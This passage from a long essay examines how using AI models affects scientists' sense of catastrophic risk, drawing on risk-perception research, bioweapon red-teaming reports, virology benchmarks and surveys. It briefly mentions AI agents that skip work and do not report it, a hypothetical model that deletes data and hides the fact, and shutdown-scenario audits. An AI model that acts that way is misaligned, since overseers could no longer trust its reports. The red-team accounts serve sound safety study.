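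After a day with GPT-5.5 Pro, Abhishek Saha felt he was becoming a conductor who no longer had to be the whole orchestra as well. The Decoder quotes him as saying that frontier models are at least as good as a "solid and indefatigable PhD student" in his area of research. He expects some mathematicians to adapt and find boundless possibilities, and others to stay sceptical to the end, like John Henry, the American folk hero who worked himself to death competing with a steam drill. Gowers judged the models' ability similarly and began to worry about how to train human PhD students. In the remarks The Decoder quotes, Saha discusses how mathematicians work and doesn't mention dangers outside mathematics.

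A theoretical physicist reports something similar in Anthropic's *Vibe physics*. He guided Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in high-energy physics using only written instructions, and had a paper after two weeks and more than 110 drafts, instead of the usual year. He found Claude fast, tireless and eager to please, but so sloppy that he needed his own expertise to tell whether it was right. He thinks this may be the most important paper he has written, because of the method rather than the physics. Anthropic makes Claude and published the account on its own website, so a user's worst doubts would probably not appear there. Still, anyone who has corrected a model through 110 drafts has seen many times how easy it is to correct.

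Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, used AI more aggressively than anyone else Understanding AI met in Philadelphia. He pays $200 a month for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which searches the literature for him, fills gaps in his proofs and reviews his drafts. But he chooses a project's topic and methods beforehand, and he wants the model to work on his ideas rather than replace them. AI is a tool for Neckrasov and the physicist because they use it as one, so their experience is little evidence of what happens when somebody gives an agent a vague goal and leaves it alone overnight.

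Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, who won a Fields Medal at the same congress as Tsimerman, thinks mathematicians will go on treating AI as a tool however strong it becomes. He expects them to supply theories and ideas while AI handles some of the technical details, and to redefine what counts as a technical detail as AI improves. Jordan Ellenberg made much the same argument in a 2014 book. He wrote that mathematics would probably be fine unless machines completely surpassed human mental powers and ended civilisation, but that exception is the catastrophe people worry about.

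Yang-Hui He, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, would be happy for AI to prove theorems. He was a string theorist until 2017, when he took an online course in machine learning. He then trained a simple neural network to predict properties of Calabi–Yau manifolds, the shapes into which string theory's extra dimensions might curl up. Like Kolda, he is therefore closer to machine learning than most mathematicians are. In the summer of 2025 he was one of 30 mathematicians who spent several days writing problems for FrontierMath, and within a month AI had solved around 10% of them. The interviewer in Bischoff's *Can AI make mathematics more human?* asks whether the prospect of a mathematical breakthrough by AI worries him. "Not at all", he replies, because he just wants to know the answers and doesn't need to prove the theorems himself. He compares this to Bach's music, which can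 move him all day even though he didn't write it.

Ken Ono wrote problems for the same benchmark that year, saw what the models could do, and was depressed for two months. The two men seem to have reacted differently because they want different things from mathematics, and neither man's mood is much evidence about the chance of a catastrophe.

How people use AI may also affect how they feel about it. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon told Understanding AI that people feel less threatened by AI as a powerful search engine than by AI that proves theorems. The most common use the reporter heard about in Philadelphia was searching for techniques from unfamiliar areas, so a regular user may rarely see AI prove theorems, the ability that unsettles other people. Avigad himself is an optimist. In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (2026), he argues that the success of AI theorem provers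 has obscured a broader vision of what AI can do for mathematics.

Nobody asked Saha, Deng or Yang-Hui He about catastrophe in these exchanges, and Schneier and Rafi chose to write about jobs. Deng was answering a high-school reporter who asked what to tell students anxious about their place in mathematics. Yang-Hui He might have said "Not at all" to a question about human extinction too, but Bischoff didn't ask one. These examples therefore don't show that using AI reassured any of them about catastrophe.

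Using a model may nevertheless make some people less worried about catastrophe. Psychologists have studied several ways this could happen, mostly with hazards much older than AI.

### Known risks and dreaded risks

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues published a study of how people judge 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. The 76 participants came from the League of Women Voters in Oregon. Some judged how much each item benefited society, and others judged its risk of death. All of them then said whether its present risk was acceptable and rated it on nine seven-point scales, such as how new the risk was, how well scientists understood it, and whether people felt a gut-level dread of it.

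The nine scales largely reduced to two dimensions, "unknown" and "dread". A risk scores high on "unknown" if it is new, poorly understood, slow to show its effects and not taken on voluntarily. It scores high on "dread" if it could kill many people at once, is likely to be fatal, and frightens people at a gut level. In later work, including Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), dread also includes a lack of control.

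A year of regular use should make AI feel less unknown to a scientist. She chose to use it, it is no longer new to her, and she usually finds out about its mistakes soon enough to correct them. None of this changes how many people an AI catastrophe would kill, or whether she could do anything to prevent it.

Some evidence suggests that the two dimensions can move separately. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study in August 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online. The table gives the average rating across the same 30 items.

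| Scale, from 1 to 7 | 1978 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Newness (7 = old and familiar) | 4.41 | 5.33 |
| Known to the people exposed (1 = known precisely) | 3.78 | 2.99 |
| Known to science (1 = known precisely) | 2.98 | 2.40 |
| Control (7 = controllable) | 3.73 | 4.32 |
| Catastrophic potential (7 = kills many at once) | 2.50 | 3.19 |
| Dread (7 = gut-level dread) | 2.85 | 2.84 |

After 35 years, people saw the risks as older, better known and easier to control, but dreaded them just as much and thought them more likely to kill many people at once. Nuclear power still had the highest dread rating of all 30 items.

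Participants also called the present level of risk acceptable in 66% of their judgements, up from 40% in 1978. Familiarity may not be the reason, because Oregon's League of Women Voters was an unusually environmentally minded group, and regulation and better technology had reduced many of the risks. Similarly, a scientist who worries less about invented references because newer models produce fewer of them is responding to a real change.

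People can also accept a risk without thinking it is small. In 2013, participants rated handguns the most dangerous of the 30 items, yet on average they wanted the risk to stay about where it was. Likewise, a scientist who says AI doesn't worry her may think that catastrophe is a real possibility but that the benefits are worth the risk. One can disagree with her about whether they are, but her lack of worry wouldn't mean she had underestimated the probability.

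### How a useful tool comes to seem safe

When a model saves a scientist two weeks, she learns that it is useful. She may also come to think it is less dangerous, though she has learned nothing about its dangers. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) suggests that people consult a general feeling of liking or disliking something when they judge its risk or its benefit, so if they like it, they rate its benefit high and its risk low.

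If this is right, the link should be stronger when people have no time to think. In their first experiment, Finucane and colleagues asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and mobile phones. About half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, with a countdown on the screen. The others could take as long as they liked.

The most useful result comes from comparing people who rated the same item. If liking an item drives both its risk and benefit ratings, people who see more benefit in alcohol should see less risk in it. Under time pressure they did, with a correlation of −0.71 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Without time pressure, the correlation was 0.07, which is close to zero. Across all 23 items, the correlation averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it.

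Their second experiment tested whether telling people about a technology's risks or benefits would change how they judged the other. *Affect, Reason, and Decision Making*, a data record (Slovic, 2009), lists nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives among the technologies used. When people read that a technology had large benefits, they judged its risks to be lower. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendić, 2021) reports two further studies that replicated this result, with some qualifications.

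So a scientist's gratitude to a model could lower her estimate of the danger. The first experiment suggests this would affect a quick answer more than an essay she spent a week on, since the average correlation was weak when the students could take their time. The effect also doesn't appear in every analysis, since average risk and average benefit had little relationship across the 30 items in both the 1978 study and Fox-Glassman and Weber's replication.

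When gratitude does lower a risk judgement, it is an error. Finucane and colleagues point out that in the real world risks and benefits tend to rise together, because people would soon ban anything very dangerous and of little use. Some risks from AI come directly from what makes it useful. For example, an agent that can run a long calculation without help can also do more damage on its own. The same psychology can also mislead people who dislike AI. A mathematician furious with OpenAI for racing to solve famous problems may find it easier to believe that OpenAI's models will kill everyone.

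### Failures too rare to notice

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared people who read about a risk with people who learned about it by trial. In the study, 100 students in Haifa chose between pairs of gambles. Half read the odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons, and each press showed one outcome drawn at random. They could press as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money.

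In one problem, the students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the 25 who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of the 25 who learned by pressing the buttons. The second group acted as though the big loss were less likely than it was, and many of them had hardly seen it. Across the problems, the median student pressed the buttons only 15 times, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its true odds.

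The paper opens with a disagreement between doctors and parents about vaccination. Parents read that a childhood vaccine causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. Doctors can read the same figure, but few have ever seen it happen. The doctors are calmer, and they usually give the better advice. People tend to give a rare event too much weight when they read about it and too little when they learn from experience. So if AI users are calmer than people who only read about escaped agents, the readers may be the ones who are wrong.

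Researchers disagree about the cause of this pattern. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) describes Fox and Hadar's view that it comes from sampling error, since people who take small samples often don't see the rare event at all. Barron and Ursino argue that people underweight rare events by more than sampling error explains. If Fox and Hadar are right, a scientist who has never seen a serious failure may be reasoning well from too little data, and more data would correct her judgment. More data might not be enough if Barron and Ursino are right.

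Suppose that a model fails seriously in one session out of every 1,000, perhaps by deleting a scientist's data and hiding the fact. She uses it every working day for 40 weeks, or 200 sessions. The chance that she never sees such a failure is

0.999^200 ≈ 0.82, or 82%.

If 1,000 scientists did the same, they would have about 200 serious failures in total. About 164 scientists would see one failure, 17 would see more than one, and the other 819 could truthfully say that they had never seen one.

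Her 200 clean sessions are some evidence that bad failures are uncommon. If the true rate were 1.5%, she would have had only about a 5% chance of getting through 200 sessions without a failure, so statisticians would put a 95% upper limit of about 1.5% on the rate. (Dividing 3 by the number of clean sessions gives a quick estimate of this limit.) Her record is strong evidence that the model doesn't fail badly once a month. But it barely helps her distinguish a rate of one in 1,000 from a rate of zero, because she would have had an 82% chance of a clean record in the first case and a 100% chance in the second.

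| Sessions with no serious failure | Chance of this if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | 95% upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99% | 28% |
| 50 | 95% | 5.8% |
| 200 | 82% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.1% |

In The Infinitesimal's *Thoughts on AI in academia*, a researcher in statistical genetics describes giving nine projects suitable for new PhD students to Codex, running GPT-5.5, and to Claude Opus 4.7. The researcher writes in that section's heading that the models "can now mimic PhD-level capabilities". A geneticist can learn a good deal about a model's ability from nine projects, which is a realistic number for a careful test. But even if a model had completed all nine without any serious misbehaviour, its true rate of serious misbehaviour could still be more than one in four projects.

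The upper limits in the table also hold only if every session tests the same model and the scientist notices every failure. If her 200 sessions were spread evenly over four models, she would have only 50 with the latest one, and the limit for that model would be 5.8%. If she noticed only half of all serious failures, the limit for 200 sessions would double to about 3%. She could easily miss half, given that Greenblatt's agents skipped substantial parts of a project and usually reported this only when he asked.

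Most importantly, the limit applies only to situations like the ones she has sampled. A mathematician who has discussed lemmas with a model 200 times may never have given it passwords or money, or told it that somebody was about to shut it down. Her 200 clean sessions put no limit on how often it would misbehave in those situations. The audits Leike describes create such situations deliberately, so she could learn more about the model's behavior in them by reading the results for an afternoon than by discussing lemmas with it for another year.

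### Near misses

People can also feel reassured after seeing a failure begin, if it does no harm. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to assess the manager of an unmanned space mission. All the participants read about the same decisions, but the mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and was saved only by luck in a third. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and higher than the one whose mission failed.

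Dillon and Tinsley also asked people whether to keep driving a Mars rover through bad weather. Participants who knew that earlier drives in such weather had ended without damage felt safer and were more willing to go on than those who didn't know this, even though everyone had the same information about the odds of damage.

With First Proof, Kolda suspected a borrowed technique only because the two models' answers were similar. If she had asked just one model, she might have credited it with a new idea. She was lucky to catch the problem, but she could instead take the story as a reason for confidence, because a mathematician did catch it.

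Some caught errors are reassuring. Stappers's computer check of Claude's rule for odd values up to 101 would have exposed most mistakes in it. If such a test catches an error, the safeguard has worked, and the scientist can reasonably expect it to work again. But she should count an error she catches only by chance, such as while rereading a page, as a failure when she estimates the model's reliability.

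### Nanotechnology and the effect of familiarity

All of this might suggest that people generally worry less about a technology as they get to know it. In the 2000s, surveys found that Americans who knew more about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules, were more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks. Many people therefore expected the public to warm to it as knowledge spread.

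Kahan, Braman, Slovic and colleagues tested whether reading about nanotechnology changes how people weigh its benefits and risks in *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009). They recruited more than 1,800 Americans, most of whom knew little or nothing about the subject. Some got almost no information, while others read two short paragraphs on its possible benefits and risks. On average, reading them made no difference to whether people thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

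The average hid a split between people with different values, which Kahan and colleagues had also measured. Among participants with little information, those who favoured individual enterprise and established authority saw nanotechnology much as those who favoured equality and collective responsibility did. Among participants who had read the paragraphs, the first group was more positive and the second more worried. People who already knew about nanotechnology before the study also tended to hold values friendly to technology, which could explain why knowledge had looked reassuring in the earlier surveys. The same selection effect could make AI users look calmer than everyone else.

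Mathematicians' reactions to AI seem to depend partly on what they value in mathematics. Yang-Hui He wants to know the answers, so he welcomes a model that finds them. The Decoder also quotes Kirwin Hampshire, a mathematician for whom creating new mathematics is a way to encounter the divine. Hampshire calls the Leiden Declaration "a well-muffled scream". A more powerful model would presumably please Yang-Hui He and distress Hampshire, even if they agreed about what it could do.

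Kahan and colleagues' result refutes the general rule that familiarity reduces concern, but it doesn't show that using AI will divide scientists the way reading about nanotechnology divided the public. The participants read for a minute or two about something most of them would never handle. A scientist who uses a model for a year gets feedback that she can't easily explain away to suit her values, since her views on private enterprise don't affect whether a lemma is false.

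### When it is reasonable not to worry

This psychology can show that some of an unworried scientist's reasons are bad, but not that she is wrong, because people can feel safe for bad reasons about something that is safe. A year of daily use without anything terrible happening gives her good reason not to expect frequent disasters in the same kind of work with the same model. But it gives her almost no reason to lower P(D|C), the probability of catastrophe if expert-level AI arrives, because her sessions did not involve such systems or the situations in which they would be most dangerous.

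She may have better reasons, which depend little on her own use. Perhaps she has studied how developers train the models and expects progress to stall. Perhaps she agrees with Garriga-Alonso that developers will have many chances to correct their mistakes before any single model could do irreparable harm. Someone disputing either view would need evidence about training or safeguards, and couldn't just point out that she enjoys using Claude.

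## Biologists and the risk of misuse

A virologist who asks a model why her experiment failed may learn something about whether anyone could use the model to kill people, which a mathematician checking a model's proof would not. Advice that helps her could also help someone who wants to cause harm. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity on its models, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that people use the same information to create a biological weapon as to create an antidote or a vaccine. The virologist can tell whether the advice is right, and she has some idea of how much training a person would need to follow it.

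A biologist needs fewer assumptions than a mathematician to explain how a capable model could lead to catastrophe, because misuse in biology doesn't require AI that matches experts in every other field. But her training may be a poor guide to how well a beginner would do in a laboratory.

### The GPT-4 testers

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it hired about 50 academics and other experts to look for dangers in it. For *OpenAI's red team*, Murgia (2023) spoke to more than a dozen of them. The testers each spent 10 to 40 hours with the model over several months, and most of those she interviewed earned about $100 an hour.

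One of them was Andrew White, a chemical engineer who uses machine learning to design new materials and so, like Kolda, was closer to AI than most of his colleagues. He got the model to suggest a new compound that could act as a chemical weapon. He told Murgia that GPT-4 would help everyone do chemistry faster and more accurately. But he also saw a "significant risk of people doing dangerous chemistry", and said this risk already existed.

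White based his judgement of danger on something he had watched the model do, which is rare among the mathematicians. He didn't say how large he thought the risk was before he began testing in September 2022, so we can't tell how far his view moved. The danger didn't put him off the technology. The University of Rochester, where he worked, reported that he saw language models as the future of chemistry, and Latent Space's *Automating Science* introduces him as a co-founder of FutureHouse, a research organisation, and Edison Scientific, a start-up.

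Lauren Kahn, who studied military uses of AI at the Council on Foreign Relations, reacted differently. She told Murgia that when she asked about cyberattacks on military systems, she hadn't expected such a detailed guide. But Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, quotes her as saying that she "didn't think it was that scary". She had spent about ten hours with GPT-4, mostly with a version that lacked the usual safety features, and had asked herself whether it was much more dangerous than Google. She decided that most of the risk came from malicious people, who existed anyway and now had another tool. Kahn is neither a biologist nor a chemist, so she was judging how useful such answers would be in a conflict rather than whether the science was right.

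OpenAI's published assessment fell between the two. The company concluded that GPT-4 could shorten the research of someone who wanted a weapon by finding obscure public information and explaining it to a non-expert, but that information was only one of several things such a person would need. OpenAI later ran a study to test this, and Anders (2024) reports in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* that the company estimated the extra risk as "at most" slight.

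### Testers in 2025 and 2026

In the summer of 2025, an AI company hired David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, to test an unreleased chatbot. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) says he was alarmed one evening when the chatbot told him how to plan an attack, and took a walk to clear his head. He found it chilling that the chatbot answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. The company then added some safeguards, which he considered insufficient.

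Relman had advised the US government on biological threats, so he already knew the idea of such an attack. He seems to have been surprised by how much of the planning the model did without being asked. This changed how he judged its capability, which in his field bears directly on the danger. But he gave no estimate of the risk before or after, and a confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the model, so other biologists can't check whether they would have been as shaken.

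Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, had warned about the dangers of synthetic biology for years. In 2023 he helped prepare a demonstration for the White House of how a chatbot could help someone start a pandemic. *How to solve AI biosecurity* reports that Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, gave the briefing. Esvelt has kept testing each company's models and has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. He thinks companies should restrict a wider range of biological information to approved users. His tests seem to have given him new examples of a danger he already believed in, just as Häggström already knew about the risks of AI before Gowers's experiment.

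The New York Times showed transcripts from Esvelt and other scientists to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins called some of the models' ideas for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, who once worked in one of the most secure laboratories in the United States, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. The companies replied that the chats didn't contain enough detail to let anyone cause harm. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but it is certainly much harder to build a working weapon than to get a correct answer from a model. Another scientist, who wanted to remain anonymous, had asked Google's research tool for a laboratory protocol. He said the answer contained errors but could still have significantly helped someone with malicious intent.

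Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that in Anthropic's own tests with biologists, people with PhDs worked much faster with Claude Mythos and Claude Opus than with the internet alone, and wrote better plans for complex virology experiments. But every plan contained a mistake that would have made the experiment fail. The models also tended to encourage the experts' bad ideas instead of telling them to try something else. One evaluator said that Mythos suggested steps that "would actually guarantee failure".

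A biologist who saw those results might reasonably become less worried about amateurs and more worried about trained people, who could find and correct some of the mistakes. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, holds roughly that view. He compares a virus to a Swiss watch and doubts that a hobbyist could take one apart and put it back together, but he worries about what experienced people could do with AI.

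Brian Hie, a computational biologist at Stanford, has used Evo, a specialised biological AI model rather than a general-purpose one, to design a virus that destroys harmful bacteria. He sees "tremendous upside" in the technology but says the latest version of Evo could design new lethal toxins. Hie and White both see the danger in their own tools and keep building them, so a biologist's enthusiasm for AI is a poor indication of how dangerous she thinks it is.

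Biologists and doctors can also become alarmed without testing anything. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. In *Anthropic report*, a response published the same day, the physician Gounder (2026) headed one section "I am very, very worried". Others were calmer about the same news, and MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) says that quite a few scientists consider the existing controls sufficient.

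The Irish Times reports that AI executives and biosecurity experts grew more worried about biological misuse after the alarm over Mythos's hacking ability and the July cyberattack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Such news could worry virologists whether or not they use AI models themselves.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Relman and Esvelt each chose their own questions, so their accounts are hard to compare. In the Virology Capabilities Test, people and models answer the same questions. SecureBio, a non-profit, developed the test, and virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions. The questions are about troubleshooting experiments, which virologists normally learn in the lab rather than from textbooks.

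In 2025, three dozen leading experts answered portions of the test and scored 22% on average. By May 2026, the latest models scored between 55% and 61% without human help, about as well as teams of top virologists, according to Hindustan Times. In an earlier comparison, ChatGPT outperformed 94% of expert virologists, which shocked the field, according to The New York Times.

The experts' score does not mean that virologists get four-fifths of their work wrong. The questions are meant to be difficult even for specialists, and in a real laboratory a virologist can run another experiment or ask a colleague. The test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new model that did well on the test, says that it measures knowledge relevant to the risk rather than the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. (The version used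 for Beam has 279 questions, compared with 322 in the original. On the 107 that don't need images, experts scored 21.1%.)

Researchers at Scale AI, an American company, also gave the test to biology novices who could consult language models. The novices averaged 28%, better than the experts but only about half of what the latest models score alone. Some of that gap may be because the novices had older models. The rest would be because they failed to get knowledge out of the models, either by asking the wrong questions or by not recognising a right answer.

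### What experts said they would conclude

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a study that asked experts in advance how a score like that should change their estimate of the danger. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to a Time article republished by Wish Pittsburgh. The panel had 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate, and 27 said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

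The experts and generalists estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they supposed that by early 2026 AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The generalists gave similar answers.

Most participants didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. SecureBio and the institute found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, about two months after the survey ended.

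The two median figures fit that expectation. If p is the probability that AI reaches the level in time, and r is the risk if it doesn't, then an expert who holds both figures must believe that

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r.

Since r can't be negative, p can't be more than 0.3/1.5, or 20%. When she learned that o3 had reached the level, she should have raised her estimate of the risk to about 1.5%, unless she had also learned something reassuring. (The medians may come from different people, so this describes an imaginary expert with consistent views rather than any member of the panel.)

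The panel also considered another case, in which AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus, and the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. The median estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their models' weights private and made their safeguards harder to get round, and if the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. So the experts thought the danger depended heavily on safeguards that a biologist can't assess by asking a model about virology. The institute's summary doesn't include an estimate of how the same safeguards would change the 1.5%.

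The experts answered a conditional question and weren't asked again after using a model, so the study can't show how hands-on use changes a biologist's view. It does show that they accepted, in principle, that a more capable model means more risk. But people don't always follow through on such forecasts. When the institute surveyed another panel later in 2025, after o3 had matched the virologists, the median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. The second panel had different members and a slightly broader definition of the outbreak, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. Some of its members may have decided that the test was weaker evidence of danger than the first panel had assumed.

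### Novices in a laboratory

Eric Xing, the machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, told CNN in the story carried by Scripps News that policy on such risks needs measurable evidence about each physical step. One large trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), provides some of that evidence. It recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no experience of laboratory biology. The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that together stand in for making a virus, in this case a harmless one.

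Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. People with AI succeeded more often at keeping human cells alive (68.8% compared with 55.3%), and they tended to get further through the other tasks before failing. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

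The trial can't rule out a useful amount of help, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they actually saw, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is fairly good evidence, though, that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. (One of the two funders with a seat on the trial's advisory board was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but the funders had no authority over the design.)

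Its two senior authors draw different lessons from the result. Joe Torres told Hindustan Times that it should temper concern about people with no scientific background. Luca Righetti said that nobody should dismiss the fact that some novices succeeded. Righetti has a point, but more than half of the novices who succeeded had no AI, so their success is more a reason to worry about determined beginners in general than about chatbots.

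The trial also tested how using a model affects people's opinion of it. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups said YouTube helped them most. Because the groups were assigned at random, earlier differences between them can't easily explain why their opinions of AI moved in opposite directions. The participants were novices judging usefulness rather than danger, so biologists might not become calmer in the same way. But two months of using the models lowered the novices' opinion of what AI could do, which is the opposite of what happened to Gowers.

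Several biologists would have expected the models to be of limited use in the lab. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, says that making a dangerous virus takes more than starting the procedure and hoping. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has recorded oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, points out that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. Torres saw this in the trial, where models often gave quick, plausible answers that were wrong.

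### How the trial changed forecasts of the danger

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its second panel to predict them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the predictions with the results. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

| Share of novices who complete the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
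|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, all 77 (including 30 biosecurity experts) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, but largely because they overestimated the novices' ability. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by about a third, while the superforecasters' imply that it would double the rate. Perhaps people who have done this work for years forget how hard it was to learn. With only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups could also be noise.

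Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the results and again estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six of them lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Here the same people gave numerical estimates of the same harm at two known dates, before and after a specific piece of evidence. None of the scientists' personal accounts provides such a comparison. But the evidence came from someone else's experiment, not from their own use of a model. They also saw one another's forecasts before answering again, which may have changed some of their answers. The 65 participants included superforecasters as well as biologists, so the figures don't show how many biologists changed their minds.

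The changes were small even though most forecasters had overestimated the novices and the models by a wide margin. That is reasonable if they thought beginners contributed little to the total risk, which also includes accidents and attacks by experts. But their median estimate of the risk rose to 0.7% when they imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

### What the trial can't say about 2026 models

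The trial began with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and participants got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last weeks. In the six months it took to publish the results, four frontier models with better biological abilities came out. Torres says these seem less likely to make the plausible errors that stopped many of his participants from succeeding. His group planned a follow-up trial for later in 2026. Until there are results from such a trial, the 5.2% measures what beginners did with 2025 models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

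Forecasters don't expect much to change. After seeing the results, they predicted that a repeat in 2026 would find a success rate of 7% among people with AI, and 11% by 2030. These forecasts could be too low or too high, because the institute's panels underestimated how soon models would match virologists on a written test and then overestimated how much models would help in a laboratory.

The result might also not carry over for reasons other than newer models. The participants had eight weeks and only four hours of training in using the models, so a patient person with more practice might do better. On the other hand, they had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials they needed, which a terrorist would have to obtain without anyone noticing. They also practised separate tasks and never had to combine them into one project.

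The trial did not measure how much AI helps trained biologists, the people Kuhn and Palacios worry about. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, also expects AI to give more help to people with advanced degrees. Anthropic's tests are more relevant to trained biologists, but they assessed written plans rather than laboratory work.

A virologist who tries a 2026 model on her own experiments can judge better than almost anyone whether its advice would help a colleague. She may be worse at judging whether it would help a beginner, because she would correct the model's mistakes with little effort and could easily forget that a beginner would follow them.

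## What surveys show about use and concern

Unlike personal accounts, a survey can show whether scientists who use AI are generally more worried than those who don't, if its organisers ask the same people about their use and their worries and compare the answers. Few large surveys of scientists include that comparison, and two of them seem to contradict each other.

### Why users can be more positive while so many are negative

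In June 2024 every employee of the Max Planck Society and the Fraunhofer Society, two German research organisations, received an invitation to an anonymous survey about AI tools at work. Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research* (2025) covers the 6,215 researchers who completed it, a group that broadly represents the two organisations. About a quarter (25.9%) used AI tools at least daily, and 22.2% never used them for work. Those who used AI tended to be more positive about what it would do for research quality, for people's skills and for society. Of the whole sample, 40.6% thought AI tools offered society more opportunities than risks, and 22.2% thought the opposite. (That the second figure equals the share of non-users is presumably a coincidence.)

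Two years later, a poll by the journal Nature found more negative views. Of the 1,907 scientists from 75 countries in the poll, published in June 2026, nearly 48% felt negative about AI, 30% felt positive and 22% were neutral. Yet about two-thirds used some form of AI tool in their research at least monthly (25% daily, 26% weekly and 15% monthly), while 34% never used one.

These results can both be right because the German finding compares users with non-users, while Nature's 48% is an average over both. Suppose everyone in the poll answered both questions. If all the non-users felt negative, they would account for 34 of the 48 percentage points. The other 14 would come from users, so 14 in every 66 users, or about 21%, would have felt negative. If none of the non-users felt negative, the figure for users would be 48 in 66, or about 73%. The actual figure for users could be anywhere between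 21% and 73%. For example, if 70% of non-users and 37% of users felt negative, the overall figure would be 48%, and users would be much more positive than non-users, as they were in Germany.

Nature also asked whether the risks of using tools such as language models to analyse data and literature outweigh the benefits, and 63% thought they did. Even if that group included every non-user, the rest of it would be users, making up 29% of the whole sample and about 44% of all users. Many scientists evidently use AI in their research while disapproving of one of its main uses.

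One reason is that they feel they have to. Nearly 60% said they would be left behind if they didn't use AI tools. Alexander Gibson, a PhD candidate in Brisbane, told Nature he had felt a "passive push" towards them. He used a language model to extract data from articles, which made his project feasible, but the model made mistakes and didn't improve the quality of the work. He could truthfully say that he uses AI and worries about it, but his worry would be about research quality.

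"AI" also meant different things in these surveys. The German questions were about AI tools in general. Nature's respondents tended to prefer models built for one scientific task to general-purpose chatbots, so some of the daily users may rarely use a frontier model. Irene Kaplow, a computational biologist at Carnegie Mellon, often uses AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the effects of genetic mutations. She complains that scientists are not sceptical enough, and she knows colleagues who apply AlphaGenome to other species even though it was trained only on human and mouse data.

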